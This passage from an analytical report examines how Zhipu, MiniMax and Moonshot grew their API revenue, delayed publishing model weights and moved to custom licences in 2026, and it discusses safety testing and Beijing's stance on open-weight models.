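The API's share of Zhipu's revenue rose from 15.2 per cent to 86.5 per cent in a year. Zhipu's installation business shrank in 2026, partly because the company chose its projects more carefully and partly because some clients moved to the API. According to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), revenue from its API and other business services grew from $9.2 million in the first half of 2025 to $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, overtaking revenue from its consumer apps. MiniMax earned about 73 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in 2025 and 60.8 per cent in the first half of 2026. The share fell because sales in China grew even faster than overseas sales, which more than tripled over the year.

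Moonshot publishes no accounts. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, after the release of Kimi K2.5, and some business clients prepaid tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Annualised revenue reached $300 million in June, according to Stanciuc's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (2026). Sacra estimates $1 billion for August, after the release of K3.

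Annualised figures make a fast-growing company look larger than it is. Zhipu's annualised revenue in August 2026 was about $1.6 billion based on the month's revenue multiplied by 12, but more than $2 billion based on the last week's revenue multiplied by 52. MiniMax used the weekly method for its $800 million figure, as 虎嗅网 pointed out. Zhipu is growing quickly, with revenue of about $133 million in August compared with $142 million in the entire first half of the year, but nobody yet knows whether that growth will last a year.

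### Whether openness caused it

Revenue grew quickly after the three companies opened their flagship models, but the timing only loosely suggests that openness caused the growth. MiniMax's best model had open weights from January 2025, yet the company earned only $9.2 million from business customers in the following six months. Moonshot's revenue reached $100 million about eight months after K2, and by then it had released a stronger model. The timing fits better for Zhipu, whose API revenue rose more than fivefold in the half-year that began with GLM-4.5. DeepSeek, the most famous open developer, made little effort to sell and took in only about 48 million yuan in 2025, judging by figures in 晚点LatePost, so free weights alone did not bring in much revenue.

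Coding agents, which use a model to write and test software over many steps, explain more of the growth. One automated task can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as a simple question. Zhipu concentrated on coding from early 2025, and 36氪's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026) linked that choice to its growth. Zhipu told shareholders that coding had become its main source of revenue, and that every sharp rise in revenue had followed an improvement in its models. By comparison, Anthropic, which sells coding agents but keeps its weights closed, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up about 1,300 per cent in a year, according to 虎嗅网. Zhipu's revenue grew by 400 per cent and MiniMax's by 283 per cent, from far smaller bases.

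Restrictions by American AI companies probably helped the Chinese startups at home. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated. Chinese programmers who wanted a coding agent had fewer options, which fits MiniMax's faster growth inside China. The restrictions don't explain demand from customers abroad, who could still buy Claude. Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February 2026, according to Sacra.

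Low prices attracted many of those foreign customers, and The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* credited demand for cheaper models. But price cuts do not explain the surge of 2026, because Zhipu and Moonshot were charging more. Zhipu's average API price roughly doubled between January and August, while use grew more than fortyfold. Moonshot's K3 launched at five to six times K2's price, the same price Anthropic had charged for Claude Sonnet 4. Meanwhile, Caixin Global's *Xiaomi slashes AI model API prices by 99% to match DeepSeek* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Xiaomi were cutting their prices. Customers who paid more for GLM and Kimi despite those cuts presumably thought they were better models.

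In August 2026, Zhipu put an unnamed model on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, and charged nothing for it. The model topped the usage rankings on its first day, when developers could not yet download it. Zhipu claimed it as GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights six days later, AGI-Signal reported. A free trial on another company's platform can evidently provide much of the publicity that people credit to open weights, at least for a company whose models are already good.

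Openness made the clearest difference for customers who want to modify the model or run it themselves. The legal AI company Harvey and the agent platform Genspark are building their own models on Chinese open ones, according to the investor who spoke to Yicai Global. But such customers don't have to pay the developer to use the model. The developers' revenue came mostly from hosted services, which customers could also have bought from a closed company. Openness therefore probably increased the use of these models more than it increased their developers' revenue.

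## What stayed closed and how the licences changed

All three companies kept publishing the weights of their flagship models after July 2025, but in 2026 they began to delay the releases. By the end of that summer, each company licensed its strongest model under its own terms instead of a standard licence.

### The flagships after July 2025

| Model | Launched | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
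| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Same day | Modified MIT, as for K2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Same day | Modified MIT, as for K2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 License |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | By 27 November 2026 | – |
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | Within days | MIT |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | Same day | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | MIT |
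| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | Zhipu's own |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Not by 25 November 2026 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 27 October 2025 | Same day | MIT |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | April 2026 | MiniMax's own, non-commercial |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | MiniMax Community License |

GLM-5.4 is the only flagship in the table without published weights. Zhipu launched it for subscribers to its coding plan, and 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that the API would follow after a safety evaluation. Zhipu said it would publish the weights too, but gave no date. *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (송, 2026) reported that the weights were still awaiting safety checks two days later. GLM-5.3's weights took two weeks, so this delay does not yet amount to a refusal.

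Zhipu released both GLM-5.3 and a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about the same time, and the two are easy to confuse. Flash has the more generous licence. Theullmodel is available for download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a licence labelled "glm-5.3", according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. It has 753 billion parameters and Flash has 321 billion, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT company noze. noze dates the full weights to 25 August, but Zhipu announced them on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

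Alibaba was less consistent. It kept its flagship Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026, but in July it promised to release the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, according to Willison's posts tagged "ai-in-china" (2026).

### Delays, special versions and video

In 2025 the companies usually released the weights with the model. In 2026 the weights came three days after launch for GLM-5.2, eleven days for K3 and M3, and fourteen days for GLM-5.3. During the delay, anyone who wants to use the new model has to use the developer's own service, and interest is highest at launch. Zhipu said it held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. Moonshot and MiniMax more likely wanted to be the only providers of K3 and M3 for a short time after launch, though Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity limited what it could gain.

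Some products are available only as services. Nobody outside Zhipu can run GLM-5V-Turbo, a model that handles images. It did not have open weights when Willison wrote about it in June 2026, although the text-only GLM-5.2 did. Moonshot sells a "Highspeed" version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster at twice the price. The pricing suggests that Highspeed is the same model on faster equipment, in which case a host with the K3.1 Pro weights can build its own fast service.

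MiniMax also kept its video models closed while it released the weights of its language models, until it opened MiniMax-H3 in early August 2026. The model generates clips of up to 15 seconds with sound. Willison's posts tagged "minimax" (2026) describe running it on a laptop, which required downloading about 115 gigabytes of files and took almost 45 minutes to generate one video.

H3's licence is narrower than those on MiniMax's early language models. It excludes some territories, although Atlas Cloud (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, quotes a MiniMax employee as saying that teams there who apply get access automatically. Only companies with less than $20 million in revenue can use MiniMax's music model, Music 3, commercially for free, according to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*. Comfy, which makes software for running image and video models, sells commercial licences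 for MiniMax's models to businesses that need one. These businesses pay either a fixed monthly fee or a yearly price based on volume, so a video model can still bring in licence fees even if anyone can download it.

### From MIT to custom licences

According to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), DeepSeek's choice of MIT for R1 led many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025. In 2026 the leading Chinese developers moved to more restrictive licences, while Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0. An unknown developer can't demand much, because hosts will pick another free model. Moonshot was in a stronger position by July 2026, when seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter on the day its weights came out (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

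MiniMax changed its terms most often. It released M1 under Apache 2.0 and M2 under MIT, then wrote a separate model licence for M2.5 in February 2026. The M2.7 licence was much stricter, requiring prior written permission for any commercial use. Users complained, and MiniMax loosened the terms for M3. Several commenters on Hugging Face thanked the company for listening, but one objected that the definition of commercial use was still so ambiguous that, read strictly, almost everything would need permission.

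The table compares the licences on the three companies' strongest models of summer 2026. It uses the licence texts on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page and MiniMax's M3 page, and descriptions of the GLM-5.3 terms by Brand and Lambert and by noze.

| | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approach the developer | Companies that sell access to models | Anyone who uses M3 commercially | Companies that sell access to models |
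| Revenue threshold | $20 million in any 12 months | $20 million a year | $10 billion in any 12 months |
| Revenue that counts | The whole company's and its affiliates' | That of the products using M3 | The whole company's and its affiliates' |
| Duty above the threshold | Separate agreement with Moonshot | Written authorisation in advance | Pass Zhipu's security review |
| Duty below it | None | Send MiniMax a one-time notice | None |
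| Credit | "Kimi K3" on products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | "Built with MiniMax M3" for all commercial use | None |
| Listed bans | None | Military use, harming minors, harmful disinformation, hate speech and others | None |

Moonshot and Zhipu define selling access in nearly the same words. A company sells access if it lets outsiders run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Building the model into a feature of a finished product or passing requests on to someone else's servers doesn't count. Moonshot also exempts purely internal use and use of K3 through its own products or hosts it has certified.

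A software company that earns $50 million a year from a coding assistant and runs the model on its own machines would owe Zhipu nothing for using GLM-5.3. It would also owe Moonshot nothing for using K3, and its revenue of about $4 million a month is too low to require it to display the name. To use M3, it would need MiniMax's written permission and would have to display the label.

If the company also starts selling developers direct access to K3 and earns a few thousand dollars from it, the full $50 million counts toward Moonshot's threshold. The company then needs an agreement "for any commercial purpose", including the coding assistant it could previously run without one. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it, which was surely what Moonshot intended.

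Zhipu's clause is equally broad. Its review requirement applies to any company with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that already sells access to models, whatever it plans to do commercially with GLM-5.3. Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai, described a narrower rule, saying that only institutions of that size that plan to offer GLM-5.3 as an outside service need a review, IT之家 reported. Brand and Lambert add that the licence does not define "affiliates", which leaves a subsidiary of a large group unsure whether the clause covers it.

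### How the terms fit each company's income

AGI-Signal attributed the differences to how each company makes money. Zhipu earns most of its revenue from its own API, so it wants its models to be widely used, hoping that developers will get used to them and eventually become paying customers. Moonshot relies more on other companies to host its models, so it has to secure payment through the licence.

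The argument works for GLM-5.3-Flash, which Zhipu released under MIT. By 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, against 94,403 for the full GLM-5.3, though its smaller size probably helped at least as much as its licence. The argument is weaker for Moonshot. AGI-Signal also reported that Moonshot's API brought in more than 70 per cent of its revenue, so both companies mainly sell access to their own models. The shortage of computing capacity is a better explanation, because it gave Moonshot more to gain from charging companies that could serve K3's customers.

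Zhipu's security review is harder to explain as a security measure. A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its customers are, and a small host with careless checks needs no review. But the clause obliges the largest cloud companies to talk to Zhipu before they sell GLM-5.3. The licence doesn't require them to pay, but Amazon agreed to share revenue when it added the model in October 2026. Zhipu may have written the clause partly with such deals in mind.

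MiniMax's terms apply to companies that make finished products as well as those that host its models, and bring it into contact with businesses that might pay for custom work. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, commissioned an Arabic model from MiniMax and announced it on 3 September 2026. The model is a version of M3 trained further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text.

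### Moonshot's talks with the cloud companies

Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over taking up to 30 per cent of what they earn from K3, according to press reports of 26 August 2026. AGI-Signal noted that the account came from three anonymous sources, that the talks were at an early stage, and that people in the industry had thought 20 per cent was about the most a developer could get. The licence sets no fee, and a host that crosses the $20 million threshold only has to negotiate.

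Moonshot already had a smaller arrangement of this kind. In July the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International announced that it would share its revenue from Kimi models at an agreed rate.

The difficulty with the American companies is working out what counts as revenue from K3. A host such as Together AI sells tokens, so its sales are easy to add up, but Amazon and Microsoft sell large customers annual contracts that bundle many products and include discounts and reserved capacity. If a customer with a 40 per cent discount uses K3 for work that would cost $1 million at list price, Moonshot's share is $300,000 based on list prices or $180,000 based on what the customer paid. Moonshot also needs to check how much K3 the cloud company sold, while the cloud company has to protect its customers' data. According to AGI-Signal, the talks had stuck on these points.

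A share of this revenue would give Moonshot less reason to close a later model.

### Danger as a reason to close

In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi team was asked about closing its models and said that danger might be a reason to do so. In July 2026, MiniMax promised to keep releasing models. Neither company said which capabilities would lead it to withhold a model's weights.

Only Zhipu has delayed a release because of a model's abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's ability to exploit them grew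 more than Zhipu intended. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-defended software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 78.0 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

A warning like this is also good advertising, and Zhipu ran those tests itself. But Anthropic's security researchers came to a similar view. In a passage that Willison quoted, they reported that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of trials, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic, however, competes with Zhipu and has its own reasons to stress the dangers of open weights.

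Two weeks of testing gives a developer time to change a model before anyone else has a copy, but whoever later downloads the weights can train the safeguards out. A developer that takes the danger seriously therefore needs to decide in advance what it will not publish. Zhipu has not published such a limit for GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.4. DeepSeek came closer in December 2026 with a policy of approving the release of weights separately from online service, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

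### What Beijing might do

The Chinese government could also close the models, and it was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to them. In public, it has mostly encouraged openness. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The tech analyst Ben Thompson suggested that the speech may have influenced Alibaba's decision to open Qwen 3.8 Max. But Moonshot had promised the weights of K3 only days before, so competition could explain Alibaba's change of mind just as well.

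Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into that line. The second of Xi's four points about AI was to ensure "security and controllability", and the words about open source go back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them. Because Beijing can stop a release, he inferred that officials had not considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk.

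Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change this. The best models need very expensive hardware, and the state already closely monitors what people do online. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger, but noted that American and British government testers had rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models well below those of the leading American ones.

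He wrote this on 17 August, three days after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and before anyone could download it. Zhipu published the weights anyway, and Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro. On 27 November People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, praised that release in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) and argued that companies could embrace open source without giving up commercial returns. Beijing's city government had earlier praised GLM-5.2 in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) because people could use it "without geographic restrictions". Officials would have had little reason to advertise foreign access if they were about to cut it off.
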